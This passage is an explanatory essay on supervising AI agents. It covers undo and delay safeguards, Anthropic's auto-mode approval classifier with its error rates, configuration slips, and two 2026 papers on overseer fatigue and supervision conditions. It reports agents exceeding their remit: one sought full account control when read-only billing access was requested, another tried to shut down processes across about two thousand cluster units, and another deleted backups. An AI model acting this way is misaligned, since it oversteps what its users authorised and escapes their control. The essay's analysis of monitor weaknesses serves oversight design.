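Undo helps with slips of every kind, including ones the designers did not foresee. If agent B keeps a deleted table in a holding area for thirty days, the engineer can recover it whether she chose the wrong mode, trusted an old display or clicked without reading.

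Recovery depends on a copy that the mistaken command cannot also delete. Grigorev's command deleted his automatic backups along with the database, and the PocketOS agent did much the same. The copy also has to last until someone notices the error. Keeping it for thirty days is plenty for a table that customers use every hour, but may be too short for one that the company opens once a year.

A delay gives people time to notice a slip before the action takes effect. GitLab's engineer recognised his slip within a second or two, so a ten-second wait might have saved the database. During the wait, the screen should describe the coming effect, for example "Agent B will delete 80,000 live customers in 60 seconds", so that the supervisor can compare it with what she intended.

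Delays add a lot of time if they apply to every step. An agent that waits one minute before each of 200 steps spends more than three hours waiting. A delay also makes it more likely that conditions will have changed by the time the command runs, so the software should check the version again at the end of the wait.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table | Yes, if a separate copy exists | Usually |
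| Sending an email | No | Usually, for a minute or more |
| Publishing a password | No, although the owner can replace the password | Usually |
| Warning the public of a real missile | No, although a correction can follow | No |
| Firing at an aircraft that appears to be attacking | No | Often not |

The last two actions are both urgent and irreversible, so designs must prevent slips before the command is given, either with separate controls for drills and live use or with a second person who can check quickly. Hawaii's two-person rule provides such a check, though it would delay the warning of a real attack by a few seconds. A command to stop an agent should never have to wait, because a delay would let the damage continue.

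### An automated check in place of the approver

If people approve requests without reading them, a company could let software decide instead. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier. In March 2026 Anthropic described how the classifier decides.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The software lets the agent read files, search code and edit files in the project folder, on the grounds that programmers can review those edits later in the project's history. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere.

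The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block the action when in doubt. The action runs if the classifier allows it. Otherwise, the classifier examines the same material again in the second stage and reasons step by step, comparing the action with more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action.

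Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real overreaching actions.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The quick answer alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The second stage reduced this to about 40, but it also made the system miss more overreaching actions. The system missed 17 percent of these, or about nine of the 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

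A wrong refusal usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns the decision to the supervisor. If the software wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, an agent would take about 5,000 of them to reach twenty wrong refusals.

The check's 89 percent in the later study with paid testers does not show that it had improved since March, because the commands were different. Anthropic also reported that about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, one of its customers, had included a refusal, and took this as evidence that the check was useful. Wrong refusals could produce the same figure. If an ordinary action has a 0.4 percent chance of being wrongly refused, a session of 25 such actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong refusal.

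Anthropic's examples from its own offices are more informative. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The check blocked this because it went far beyond the request. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster.

In these cases, the agent did more than anyone had asked. The supervisor's slips are harder for such a check to catch. If the engineer types "empty the live customer table" to agent B when she meant to ask for a count of its rows, the classifier receives a clear instruction and an action that carries it out, so her slip looks like permission. The check might still flag the command because it is so destructive, but it cannot compare the command with what she meant to type.

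Strict prohibitions offer more protection here. Anthropic has added rules that block an action in auto mode even if the user asks for it. If the engineer's company uses such a rule to block emptying live tables, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and either step gives her a chance to notice what she typed.

### Slips that move into the settings

Supervisors who automate approvals with a classifier can still make mistakes when they configure it. Someone has to specify which code repositories, storage and services to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. An engineer who approves the wrong request affects one action, but if she adds the wrong storage folder to the trusted list, the classifier may misjudge every action that involves that folder until somebody notices.

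Passi and Singh use "steering" for the work of setting an agent's limits and giving it guidance before it starts. They call this a demanding task that places considerable responsibility on users. A supervisor has to foresee failures she has not yet seen. If she gives too little guidance, the agent has to guess, but spelling out everything defeats the purpose of delegating.

Auto mode also adds one more mode to lose track of, and the software can leave it without a command. After three refusals in a row, it switches agent B to waiting for approval, and the engineer finds this out when she returns. The change is fairly safe because it reduces what the agent can do alone, but she may lose an afternoon's work if she expected the agent to continue.

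Supporters of the check can answer that people who approve actions by hand also depend on settings. Many have written broad allow rules, and according to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most of these choices were probably deliberate, so the figure is not a count of slips, but they show that people using manual approval had already left many decisions to their settings.

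A colleague can also review a settings file calmly, which is hardly possible with a request that the engineer answers in sixteen seconds. The check should be compared with how people actually approve requests. Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, so the check could make a fair number of errors and still do better than people.

This reply is strong for routine work but answers only part of the objection. The testers only approved or rejected commands, so the comparison leaves out errors in choosing a mode or writing a trusted list. A study that covered those errors would have people set up an agent, return to it days later and give it new work.

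Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and advises against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes systems. For agent B, this suggests letting the check handle routine actions, using strict rules to block the worst ones, and having the engineer review a few changes to live data. She might not review those few carefully, but at least she would not have answered forty harmless requests first.

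### Friction, skill and responsibility

Two papers from the summer of 2026 argue that better buttons and checks are not enough. Both cover human oversight in general and mostly discuss the agent's failures. Their proposals are also relevant to slips, because they concern what a supervisor can see and how much attention she has left.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who rely on AI agents get less practice at the work, lose some of the skill they need to judge it, and become less alert while watching. Companies may make this worse by training agents on users' approvals. If a tired supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, training can reward the agent for producing more of them.

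Proposed safeguards include deliberate friction, such as having supervisors record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, as well as regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and reviewers who do not benefit from the approval. Practice without AI should help people recognise a bad plan, but it would do less to prevent slips, since skilled people make them too. Breaks and shorter shifts address attention more directly. Friction could lose its effect if it became routine, because an engineer who must answer "What assumption does this approval rest on?" forty times a day will soon give a stock answer.

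Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal for reducing habitual approval may be planted errors. An organisation occasionally inserts a known error into an agent's output and records whether the supervisor catches it. A miss can trigger a break, a change of duties or more training. These tests measure performance directly, which an approval rate cannot do. They might also change behaviour, because someone who meets a bad request every fifty approvals has more reason to read each request than someone who meets one every two thousand. The planted error must be harmless if the supervisor approves it, and the supervisor should know that the organisation uses such tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the tests without overseeing any better.

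They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. The distinction is reasonable, but their paper reviews other research and does not test their remedies together. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

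Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society in July, put more weight on the conditions in which people supervise. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide ways to intervene, through pause buttons and approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

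Their fieldwork shows that a result can look correct even when the method is wrong. In the biology laboratory they studied, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the scientists found the error only when they examined the steps.

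A complete record might not have helped a busier reviewer. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that matter for the task. One scientist in the laboratory checked an analysis of a walking fly by plotting its left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they did not, he knew at once that something was wrong. A count of live customers could give the engineer a similar check, since a sudden drop to zero would show that the result was not what she intended, even if agent B reported success.

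They also want organisations to decide who may stop an agent, withdraw its access and demand its records, and to give those people the time and training to do so. Otherwise the person closest to a failure takes the blame, even when designers and managers made the failure likely. For example, the engineer may be blamed for typing in the wrong window, even if someone else decided that she should supervise three agents in identical windows.

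Both papers describe automating part of the reviewer's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only for properties that do not require judgement, such as whether a table is empty or a backup exists. Anthropic's classifier goes further by also judging whether a user's words amount to consent.
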